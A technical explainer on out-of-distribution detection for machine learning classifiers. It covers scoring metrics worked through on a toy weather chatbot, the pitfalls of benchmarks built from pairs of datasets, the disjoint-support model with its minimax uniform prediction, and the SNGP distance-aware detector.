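# Formal models of out-of-distribution data and what they imply for testing detectors

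## What OOD detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine learning model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. Most models cannot decline such an input. In an example from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a program that sorts photographs of food into dishes also assigns a dish to a selfie. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags the selfie so that a person or a fallback routine can deal with it. This matters in medicine or driving, where a confident wrong answer can hurt someone.

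*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes OOD detection from the related task of misclassification detection, which looks for a model's mistakes on familiar kinds of input. If a weather chatbot mistakes a question about wind for one about rain, it has misclassified the question. A request to move money between bank accounts is OOD for that chatbot however it replies.

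### From a classifier's confidence to a decision

The weather chatbot comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Its users can type anything, and for each message it must either call one of its weather functions or abstain. At its core sits a classifier, a program that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. Suppose the list has three entries: rain, temperature and wind. For each message the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into positive shares that add up to one:

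pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a share of about 0.94. The largest share is the classifier's softmax confidence. The shares of the three weather classes must add up to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". If a user asks the chatbot what temperature to roast a chicken at, the word "temperature" alone may push one class's share close to one.

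A probability distribution gives how likely each possible input is. Images and other inputs with continuous values need a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Adding up the density over a region gives the chance that an input lands there. The support of a distribution is the region of input space where it can produce data. In-distribution (ID) data are inputs drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD data are inputs drawn from some other distribution. A training set is a finite sample, so a question about rain in a town that no training example mentions is still ID, even though it is new to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues place weather questions and all other messages in two separate regions, which is one of several formal choices.

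The distribution behind a real training set is unknown, so a detector uses a substitute. It computes a detection score s(x) for each input x, which is higher for inputs that look more like ID data. If s(x) is at least a threshold λ, the detector accepts the input, and otherwise it flags it as OOD. The developer picks λ. A higher λ flags more of the questions the chatbot shouldn't answer, but also more of the ones it should.

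Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the softmax confidence itself. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They also showed that the confidence value means little on its own. When they fed random noise into a classifier for handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the fast growth of the exponential function, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the softmax probabilities. The confidence can still work as a detection score because real digits tended to get even higher confidence than the noise, and a detector needs only that ordering.

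A chatbot's classifier can be accurate on familiar requests and still miss many unfamiliar ones. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 22,500 short requests covering 150 things an assistant might do, and 1,200 requests outside all 150, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They put a threshold on the confidence of BERT, then a leading language model. It classified 96% of the supported requests correctly but caught only 52% of the unsupported ones.

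### Ten messages, scored by hand

Three measures are the most common in the literature, and ten invented messages are enough to compute them all. ID is the positive class throughout, so a true positive is a weather question the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD message it accepts.

| Weather question (ID) | Score | Other message (OOD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow? | 0.97 | What temperature should I roast a chicken at? | 0.90 |
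| How windy is it in Oslo? | 0.93 | Is my train delayed? | 0.62 |
| How cold will it get tonight? | 0.91 | Book a table for two | 0.55 |
| Do I need a coat? | 0.74 | Who won the match? | 0.45 |
| Grim out there later? | 0.55 | What is 15% of 80? | 0.38 |

With λ set at 0.70, the detector accepts four of the five weather questions and wrongly flags "Grim out there later?". It flags four of the five other messages and wrongly accepts the roast chicken message. The true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20%.

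These rates depend on the choice of λ. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice by measuring the area under the plot of true positive rate against false positive rate as λ sweeps over all its values. The area equals the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The top three weather questions each score above all five OOD messages, which contributes 15 to the total. The coat question scores above four, which adds 4. The last question scores above two and ties with the restaurant booking, which adds 2.5. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.86. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

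FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five weather questions, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so λ has to drop to 0.55. At that threshold it also accepts the chicken, the train and the restaurant booking, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. A detector can have a respectable AUROC but an FPR95 that makes it useless in practice, because a few low-scoring ID inputs force the threshold down. On a recent and deliberately hard set of images, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found no combination of classifier and detector with an FPR95 below 51%.

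AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, brings in something the other two leave out. Recall is the true positive rate again. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are ID, and it depends on the OOD share α, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. If the detector accepts a fraction T of ID inputs and a fraction F of OOD inputs, then

precision = (1 − α)T / ((1 − α)T + αF)

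As the threshold drops past each of the five weather questions in turn, precision is 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8. The average of these values, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), is 0.885. If every OOD message arrived ten times, α would rise from 0.5 to 0.91. AUROC would stay at 0.86 and FPR95 at 60%, because both are calculated from rates within each group. But the last two precision values would fall to 4/14 and 5/35, which would lower AUPR to 0.69 even though the detector hadn't changed.

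Rare OOD inputs cause the opposite problem. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a study of detection on graph data, warns that they can make AUROC look too optimistic. To extend the ten-message example, suppose 10 in every 1,000 messages are OOD and λ is again 0.70. The detector flags 8 of those 10, along with 198 weather questions. Weather questions then make up 96% of the flagged messages, but the AUROC is still 0.86.

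AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier for film reviews against reviews of other products, AUROC was 0.95. AUPR was 0.99 with ID as the positive class and 0.60 with OOD as the positive class. Random scores would have given AUPRs of 0.89 and 0.11, because most of the test inputs were film reviews. The 0.60 is arguably more impressive because it is further above the random result.

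Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, sometimes within one project. The first version of the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID as positive. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD as positive and gives higher scores to inputs that look more OOD. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change AUROC, but FPR95 becomes the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the table, catching all five OOD messages takes a threshold above 0.90, which also flags two weather questions, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. Both definitions are in current use. *What Information Matters?* defines FPR95 as a rate of ID samples misclassified as OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), from the same month, defines it the other way round. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod,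 Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, declares OOD the positive class but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of the *ID* data is correctly classified. Readers comparing FPR95 across papers therefore have to check the definition each time.

### One dataset against another

All these measures need test inputs with known ID and OOD labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel got them with little effort by training a classifier on one public dataset, using that dataset's held-out test images as ID, and using a different dataset as OOD. AUROC was 0.95 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of scenes from the SUN dataset as OOD. It was 0.85 for a classifier of handwritten digits with letters in printed typefaces as OOD. According to *A Unified Survey*, earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data,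 so reusing public datasets made testing much easier, and the method became widely used. Yang and colleagues add the rule that the two datasets must not share any class labels.

The recipe measures how well a score separates two particular collections. Whether that is the same as separating familiar from unfamiliar depends on what "unfamiliar" covers, and naming two datasets does not define it. Collections differ in subject, but also in cameras, cropping and image quality. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that OOD images taken from other sources may carry such differences, and that a detector can exploit them.

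Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured a related effect in detectors fitted with OOD examples. They fitted a linear rule to a network's internal features, using CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, as the ID data. When they fitted the rule with other images from the OOD dataset used in the test, average AUROC was 0.945. When they used different OOD datasets for fitting, it fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score fitted without OOD data. The rule had largely learned to recognise particular datasets, so a very high AUROC under the recipe can come from something other than an ability to detect novelty. Not every use of OOD examples has this problem, since choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate AUROC in this way. The softmax baseline is also unaffected, because it uses no OOD data for fitting.

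Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern in which datasets were used as OOD data. They also report that existing work, including theoretical work, did not define OOD relative to a given ID distribution, and they propose such a definition.

For example, the chatbot's developers could test it on bank requests, film reviews, weather questions in German or weather questions full of typing errors. Each test would produce an AUROC, but each AUROC would measure something different. Larson and colleagues had an explicit list of 150 supported requests to judge against, yet only about 69% of the messages that crowd workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope.

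### What has shifted, and whether to flag it

The bank requests and the misspelt weather questions depart from the training data in different ways. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, such as a class absent from training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look. The same paper's example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs showed dogs on grass. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y given the input X. Most work on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, but *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) observes that the benchmarks do not specify which kind of shift they are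 meant to capture.

Either kind can be slight or drastic. Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD data hardly resemble them. For the chatbot, the roast chicken is near and the percentage sum is far. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a system to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then gave it tweets and blog posts. AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blog posts. They attributed the lower score to blogs being closer to newspapers in style.

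A system can respond to an unusual input by flagging it or by giving the right answer anyway, which is called OOD generalisation. Neither "cat" nor "dog" is right for the fox, so the classifier can only abstain. The dog in the raincoat has a correct label on the list. Depending on what the system is for, a detector that flags it may have prevented an error or discarded a good answer.

Zhang and colleagues think a model should recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so they count such images as ID in their "full-spectrum" tests. Yang and colleagues agree for most image classification, but say that developers in high-risk work such as medical imaging may want a model that refuses anything departing from its training data. Gutbrod and colleagues go further for medical imaging. They would evaluate detection and generalisation separately, and test whether detectors can tell ordinary ID images from covariate-shifted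 ones. Flagging a brain scan because it came from an unfamiliar scanner would therefore be an error in a full-spectrum test but a correct detection in the test Gutbrod and colleagues want.

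## Splitting the input space into seen and unseen regions

One way to avoid such disputes is to define OOD data by location alone. Liu and colleagues call an input ID if it lies in R, the region of the input space that the training data come from, and OOD otherwise. This is a disjoint-support model, in which the ID and OOD distributions can never produce the same input.

Let x be a message to the weather chatbot and y its label, one of K classes. With rain, temperature and wind, K is 3. Liu and colleagues write the probability of each label as a sum of two parts:

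p\*(y | x) = p\*(y | x, x ∈ R) · p\*(x ∈ R) + p\*(y | x, x ∉ R) · p\*(x ∉ R)

The star marks true probabilities, and p without a star is a classifier's prediction. The vertical bar means "given", ∈ means "in" and ∉ means "not in". So p\*(y | x, x ∈ R) is the true probability of label y for a message x in the seen region R, and p\*(y | x, x ∉ R) is the same probability for a message in the unseen region. The factors p\*(x ∈ R) and p\*(x ∉ R) weight the two parts and add up to one. Liu and colleagues call p\*(x ∈ R) the domain probability.

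All training examples come from R, so a classifier can learn the first part of the sum and gets no data on the second.

The boundary of R depends on how one describes R. In the chatbot example, R holds the weather questions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, adds a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For this classifier, the unseen region is all images without handwritten digits. It can include whole datasets of photographs, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge some overlap where a photograph contains numbers.

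Both descriptions are based on content, but the equation requires R to be the support of the training distribution. A weather question in German belongs in R by content. But if the developers collected messages only from people writing in English, the training distribution cannot produce that question, so it lies outside the support. The argument that follows also depends on there being no training data outside R.

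### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose every training message is in English, and consider two worlds. In World 1, German is as we know it, and "Ist es windig?" has the label wind. In World 2, the German words for wind and rain have swapped meanings, so the same message has the label rain. English messages have the same frequencies and labels in both worlds.

The probability of drawing a particular set of n training examples is a product with one factor per example, p\*(xᵢ | xᵢ ∈ R) · p\*(yᵢ | xᵢ). Every factor concerns an English message, so it is the same in both worlds. The training set is therefore equally probable in World 1 and World 2, however large n is. Someone who thought World 1 was nine times as likely as World 2 before seeing the training set should still think so afterward.

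A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier in both. The classifier's label for "Ist es windig?" is wrong in at least one of them. Over all German questions about wind and rain, its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 100%, so in one world it gets at least half of these questions wrong.

An English speaker would choose World 1 at once, because "windig" looks like "windy". That is a sensible guess, but it relies on something the training examples do not contain, namely that words with similar spellings tend to have similar meanings across languages. (They don't always. Italian "caldo" looks like "cold" and means "hot".)

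Disjoint support makes the unseen labels unknowable only if nothing links them to the labels in the seen region. This premise is easy to miss because the equation has no symbol for it. In 2020, Liu and colleagues mention only that they do not assume the two parts are similar. The 2022 version is more explicit and calls the OOD part "unconstrained". Other researchers accept the split without the premise. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) defines its task by training and test supports that do not intersect, but the goal is still a model that predicts well on the test support.

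The two-worlds argument also concerns only labels. R is the same region in both worlds, so a detector that flags German messages is right in both. ID data carry some information about where R lies, but the model does not specify how much.

### When a rule carries over

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the two-worlds case. It considers an infinite list of possible inputs and a set of candidate rules, one of them true, that each give every input one of two labels. The test distribution gives every input some positive probability. For any set of three or more rules, there is a training distribution on which every learning algorithm fails, and this distribution can have infinitely many inputs in its support. However many examples an algorithm receives, there is a rule in the set for which its error is above a fixed level at least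 half the time.

The proof uses any three of the rules. Since there are only two labels, at least two of the three must agree on any given input. There are three pairs of rules and infinitely many inputs, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, the two rules in that pair generate identical training data, so they correspond to World 1 and World 2. Wherever they disagree, any answer is wrong under one of them. If they disagree on 20% of test inputs, the learner's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 20%, so one of them is at least 10%.

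The theorem shows that some training distribution fails for each set of rules, but not that every training distribution with a gap in its support fails. Yang, Li and colleagues also prove that if the training distribution can produce every input and the set of rules is finite, one sample size is enough whichever rule is true. For example, suppose there are three rules and any two of them disagree on at least 10% of training inputs. The chance that 100 examples fail to separate some pair is then at most 6 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00016.

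A gap between the training and test supports does no harm if the labelling rule on one side constrains the rule on the other tightly enough. Yang, Li and colleagues cite a bound by Chen, Ma and Li (2025) for finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of q states they are in. If such a machine produces the labels, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine the label of every longer string. For a five-state machine, the labels of all strings of up to eight symbols determine the labels of million-symbol strings, even though the two sets of strings are disjoint. This result depends on restricting the rules to small automata. Real networks often miss such links. Yang, Li and colleagues mention models that fit five-digit addition perfectly and then fail on six digits.

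*Into the danger zone* (2026) considers a case with continuous inputs, where the training data come from a box and the test data from a larger box around it. It finds that errors still converge, at a rate that depends on how far the larger box extends.

For less tidy problems, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a weaker kind of link. A classifier might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red, then tested on photographs in which that pixel is yellow. The rules "label by animal" and "label by animal, but swap the labels if the pixel is yellow" both fit the training data perfectly. Nobody expects a real classifier to follow the second rule, but the training data do not exclude it. Aaronson, Lee and Li compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green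 until some future date and blue afterwards, so that every emerald seen so far is both green and grue.

Their answer is to prefer rules that use few features of the input. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every such rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε on certain other distributions too. The condition is that the features used by either the true rule or the learned rule are distributed as they were in training. All other features may change without limit. The number of examples required grows roughly as

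(d + k log n) / ε

where d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. Because n enters only through its logarithm, having a million features to choose from costs little.

The condition can hold even when the training and test distributions share no inputs. Photographs with a yellow pixel could not have occurred in training, but a rule that looks only at the animal still applies to them unchanged. The theorem does not cover the swapping rule, because that rule uses the pixel, whose distribution has changed. A tight enough limit on k also excludes the swapping rule. All this assumes that the right features are given. Goodman pointed out that for people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would be the word with the complicated definition.

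Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data, training a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and testing it on Texans. When the model used about 100 of the 711 available columns, its accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, accuracy was 87.6% on Californians and 77.3% on Texans. The result fits the theory, but the experiment does not test the theorem's condition, because the researchers measured the shift in each column separately and the true rule is unknown.

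A detector that follows the split would flag every photograph with a yellow pixel, even if the classifier would label them all correctly. Those flags are correct by the definition of R, but whether they are useful depends on a link between the regions that the equation does not include.

### The safest prediction for an unseen message

Liu and colleagues use a game to decide what a classifier should predict outside R if there is no link. A designer chooses the predictions p, and an opponent then chooses the true labels in the unseen region to maximize the loss. The minimax prediction is the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

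The result depends on the choice of loss. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, will not do. If half of all weather questions are about rain, a chatbot that ignores the message and always answers "rain, 50%" is perfectly calibrated. Liu and colleagues use strictly proper scoring rules instead, which are losses whose average is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probabilities. One of these is the Brier loss. If the true class is k, it is

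(1 − pₖ)² + the sum of pⱼ² over all other classes j

Averaged over all messages, the loss has a seen part and an unseen part. With α as the OOD share,

total loss = (1 − α) · loss in R + α · loss outside R

The next step relies on disjoint support. Because no message lies both inside and outside R, the opponent's choice of labels outside R doesn't affect the loss inside it, and the designer can choose predictions outside R without changing any inside it. One can therefore find the minimax prediction for each part separately. If the same message could be either ID or OOD, a single prediction would have to serve for both, and this separation would fail. The step also assumes that the designer can choose the prediction for each message independently. In a real network, all predictions depend on the same weights, so changing the output for German messages can also change the output for English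 ones.

Inside R, the proof takes the learned predictions as given. Outside R, the opponent can choose the worst label for each message separately, so it is enough to solve the game for one message. Expanding the square turns the Brier loss into

1 − 2pₖ + (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

The opponent can only affect the term −2pₖ, so it makes the loss largest by choosing the class with the smallest predicted probability. Since the K probabilities add up to one, the smallest is at most 1/K and the sum of their squares is at least 1/K. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 1 − 2/K + 1/K = 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction, with 1/K for every class, reaches this minimum.

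With three classes the numbers are as follows.

| Prediction (rain, temperature, wind) | Loss if rain | Loss if temperature | Loss if wind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For two classes, the minimum is 1/2. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also gives a minimum of 1/4 for a version of the loss that counts only one of the two classes.

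The uniform prediction is also the minimax answer for the log loss, −log pₖ. With three classes, its worst-case loss is 1.10, compared with 2.30 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Liu and colleagues prove the result for a whole family of losses, the Bregman scores, using a theorem from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the prediction with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, is the minimax prediction. Liu and colleagues' proof mistakenly calls the function that defines each score concave, although the two examples it gives are convex. The argument works for convex functions, so the result still holds. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should adopt the minimax criterion, but *Density-Softmax* (2023) reuses both the lemma and the separation step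 to argue that its own method is optimal.

The uniform prediction increases the loss when the classifier would have been right. On a German question about rain, its loss is 0.67, whereas the confident prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would have had a loss of 0.06. If the confident prediction is right with probability r, its average loss is 1.46 − 1.4r, which is below 0.67 once r exceeds about 0.57. So a classifier that picks the right class for 60% of unseen messages has a lower average loss with confident predictions than with uniform ones. In a footnote to the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform answer is conservative. Their example is a pickup truck shown to a classifier that has "truck" among its classes, where a non-uniform prediction is sensible. The cases they have in mind are more like a cancer prognosis model, where the true class may be a different cancer that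 needs entirely different treatment.

### What the domain probability can mean

Liu and colleagues combine the two answers into one formula:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, x ∈ R) · p\*(x ∈ R) + (1/K) · p\*(x ∉ R)

The formula works as a switch that uses the learned prediction inside R and the uniform prediction outside, although it looks like a blend of the two. A particular message, such as "How windy is it in Oslo?", is either in R or outside it, so its probability of being in R is 1 or 0, and one of the two terms vanishes. Liu and colleagues describe the formula the same way in words, and the proof gives the same result.

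The formula looks like a blend because a condition was dropped. The 2020 paper's first equation starts from the joint probability of the label and x ∈ R, given x, which equals p\*(y | x, x ∈ R) · p\*(x ∈ R | x). The next line has p\*(x ∈ R) as the second factor instead, without "given x", and the 2022 version leaves out the starting line.

Without the condition, p\*(x ∈ R) is the share of all messages that are ID, or 1 − α, as in the formula for the total loss. Putting that number into the blend gives worse predictions than the switch on both seen and unseen messages. Suppose half of all messages are OOD and a seen message has true label probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the classifier has learned these exactly, its average Brier loss on the message is 0.34. Blending the prediction equally with the uniform one gives (0.57, 0.22, 0.22) and raises the loss to 0.42. On an unseen message with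 the same learned prediction, the blend has a worst-case loss of 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the uniform prediction that the switch uses.

A real blend makes sense only if it is uncertain whether the message lies in R. In practice this is always uncertain, because developers have only a finite sample from R. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that training sets can have "holes", such as a breed missing from a set of dog photographs. The support may actually have a gap there, or more photographs might fill the hole.

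A detector can wrongly accept unseen regions even with unlimited training data. In an example from *Local Support Learning* (2026), the training data are spread evenly over two intervals, from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, and a developer fits a single bell curve to them. With unlimited data, the curve's mean settles at 0, so its density is highest in the middle of the empty gap. Any density threshold that accepts both intervals also accepts everything between −1 and 1. The paper argues more generally that no training objective computed on ID data alone can measure what a detector wrongly accepts outside the support. That information has to come from outside the data, for example from a preference for accepting the smallest possible region.

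Let q be the probability, given everything the developer knows, that a message lies in R. The blend with weight q is not the minimax prediction here. Suppose the learned prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and q is 0.4, so the blend is (0.52, 0.24, 0.24). An opponent who controls the labels of unseen messages will avoid rain, since the blend gives it the highest probability, and the expected loss will be 0.73. The uniform prediction would have limited it to 0.67. The minimax proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the split between seen and unseen messages is known. The blend is the right prediction if we assume that the labels of unseen messages are spread evenly over the classes on average, but the minimax argument was meant to avoid relying on any such belief about the unseen region.

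The probability can also lie strictly between 0 and 1 if the ID and OOD distributions can both produce the same message, as in Meinke and Hein's mixture, which Liu and colleagues cite as a precedent. But then the supports overlap, so the separation step no longer applies.

Liu and colleagues write that they meant the formula to show that a good predictor has to take the domain probability into account, not to serve as a practical algorithm. A version of that conclusion holds despite the objections, because a predictor that cannot tell seen messages from unseen ones cannot apply the switch. Their detector, SNGP, uses distance from the training data as a stand-in for membership, which adds the assumption that unseen messages lie far away.

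### What the model asks of a test

Under this model, OOD test data must come from outside the training support R. If they do, a detector can in principle be perfect, with an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0, by scoring every input in R as 1 and every other input as 0. Any worse result is due to the detector's failure to locate R, because all errors are avoidable.

The requirement is hard to verify because no finite sample can prove that the training distribution could never produce a given input. Whoever builds the test therefore has to argue from how the data came about, as with the chatbot's English-only messages. Content labels are not enough, as the MNIST example of numbers in photographs shows.

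Requiring disjoint supports is also a weak condition. Two collections of photographs that differ only in the colour of one corner pixel meet it, and a detector that reads that pixel gets a perfect score. A detector that relied on the differences in source that Rozumnyi and colleagues warn about would also get a perfect score. The model provides no basis for penalising either detector, because it defines an input as OOD whenever it lies outside R, regardless of the reason.

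Developers must also not tune the detector on the OOD data used in the test. If they choose a threshold or a network setting using film reviews, film reviews are no longer unseen. Tuning on other OOD data is less obviously wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will work elsewhere in the unseen region unless the different parts of that region are linked. In another example from *Local Support Learning*, a classifier perfectly separates the training data from a contrasting sample to their right on a line. It still accepts everything from −10 to 0, to the left of the training data, where it had no examples of either kind. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the main setting of their detector by its effect on predictive performance, which requires no OOD data.

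In the minimax argument, the opponent may choose any labels anywhere outside R, but even a clean test set is only one sample from one distribution. Testing on it can give evidence of a failure, but it leaves the rest of the unseen region untested even when the detector does well. The argument also concerns the loss on the labels of unseen inputs, and OOD test sets usually don't have those labels. They are used to measure how well a detector's score ranks ID inputs above OOD ones.

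A predictor can be optimal in the minimax sense and still do badly on that measure. Suppose it gives a uniform prediction for every OOD message, as the theorem prescribes. Suppose also that 10% of weather questions are so vague that all three labels are equally likely, as might be true of "Grim out there later?". The right prediction for those questions is also uniform, so their softmax confidence of 1/3 ties with that of every OOD message. If all other weather questions get a higher confidence, AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that accepts 95% of the weather questions must accept some of the vague ones, and therefore every OOD message, so FPR95 is 100%.

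## A detector built on the split, and its test datasets

Liu and colleagues designed SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) to make a classifier's uncertainty reflect distance from the training data, a distance that an ordinary classifier's confidence does not measure.

### Confidence far from the data

A typical classifier has hidden layers that turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), its features, and an output layer that computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. A decision boundary is where two classes tie for the largest logit. Confidence is low near a boundary and high far from it, whether or not any training examples are nearby.

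Plots of two-dimensional data show this. Liu and colleagues trained networks on two flattened clouds of points ("two ovals") and on two crescents ("two moons"), with 500 points per class. They held out a separate cloud of OOD points from training. A deep ensemble, which averages ten separately trained networks, assigned high uncertainty to points along the boundary and low uncertainty to the OOD cloud. MC dropout, which averages several runs of one network with random units switched off, did the same. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, found the same pattern on the two moons for a softmax classifier and for an evidential network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities.

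Confidence can even grow with distance from the data. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. A network of such units is a function made of linear pieces. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a last piece, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose the three logits at distance t are t, t/2 and 0. The softmax confidence is then 0.67 at t = 2 and 0.993 at t = 10, and it approaches 1 as t grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf analysed this overconfidence of ReLU networks in 2019 and looked for ways to reduce it. Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can't go arbitrarily far from the data, but nothing in the network makes confidence fall as an input moves away.

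The hidden layers can also lose the information a detector needs. A chatbot trained to tell questions about rain, temperature and wind apart needs to keep only the information that separates those three classes. It may give "What temperature should I roast a chicken at?" the same features as a question about tomorrow's temperature, in which case no output layer can tell them apart. This is called feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to neural collapse, in which a trained classifier gives all inputs of a class nearly the same features. Neural collapse need not hurt detection, because the questions about tomorrow's temperature can share nearly the same features as long as the chicken question's features remain different. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution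 Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse helped OOD detection.

### Distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, u(x), has the form

u(x) = v(d(x, R))

Here d(x, R) is the average distance from x to the training data, and v is a monotonic function that is increasing in practice. The distance comes from a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs.

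Using the average distance to the training points is a problem when the data have a gap. If the training points are at −3, −2, 2 and 3 on a line, their average distance is 2.5 from the point 0, in the middle of the gap, but 2.75 from the point 2.5, which lies between two training points. The formula therefore implies that a classifier should be less uncertain at 0 than at 2.5. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest training point, which is 2 at 0 and 0.5 at 2.5.

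Liu and colleagues give a Gaussian process as the classic distance-aware model, but it behaves more like the nearest-point version, so it fits the intention behind the definition better than the formula does. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at two points have a correlation of exp(−distance²/2). Knowing the function's value at one point therefore reduces uncertainty nearby but has almost no effect far away. If we know the function exactly at the four training points, its variance is 0.03 at 2.5 and 0.95 at 0, out of a maximum of 1.

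### Two changes to a network

SNGP replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process that works on the features. Far from all training features the correlations vanish, so the predicted logits go to zero and their variance goes to its maximum. Equal logits give every class the same probability, which is the minimax prediction outside R. At intermediate distances, the 2022 version of SNGP divides the logits before applying the softmax function:

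p = softmax(logits / √(1 + (π/8) · variance))

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 when the variance is zero and 0.62 when it is 20.

An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP approximates it with about a thousand cosine functions that have fixed random weights, and needs only one run of the network per input. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for the ensemble. Because cosines repeat, the approximation adds ripples that the exact process's predictions don't have.

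This output layer measures distances between features, so it helps only if those reflect distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore want the hidden layers to satisfy a two-sided bound:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The middle term is the distance between the features of x and x′, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since different inputs must have different features. The upper bound limits how far a tiny change in the input, such as faint noise in an image, can move the features.

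Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. Each block then multiplies that distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α, and these bounds multiply from block to block. With α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, the lower bound L₁ is about 0.0002 and the upper bound L₂ is about 130, so the network may still shrink some distances 4,000-fold.

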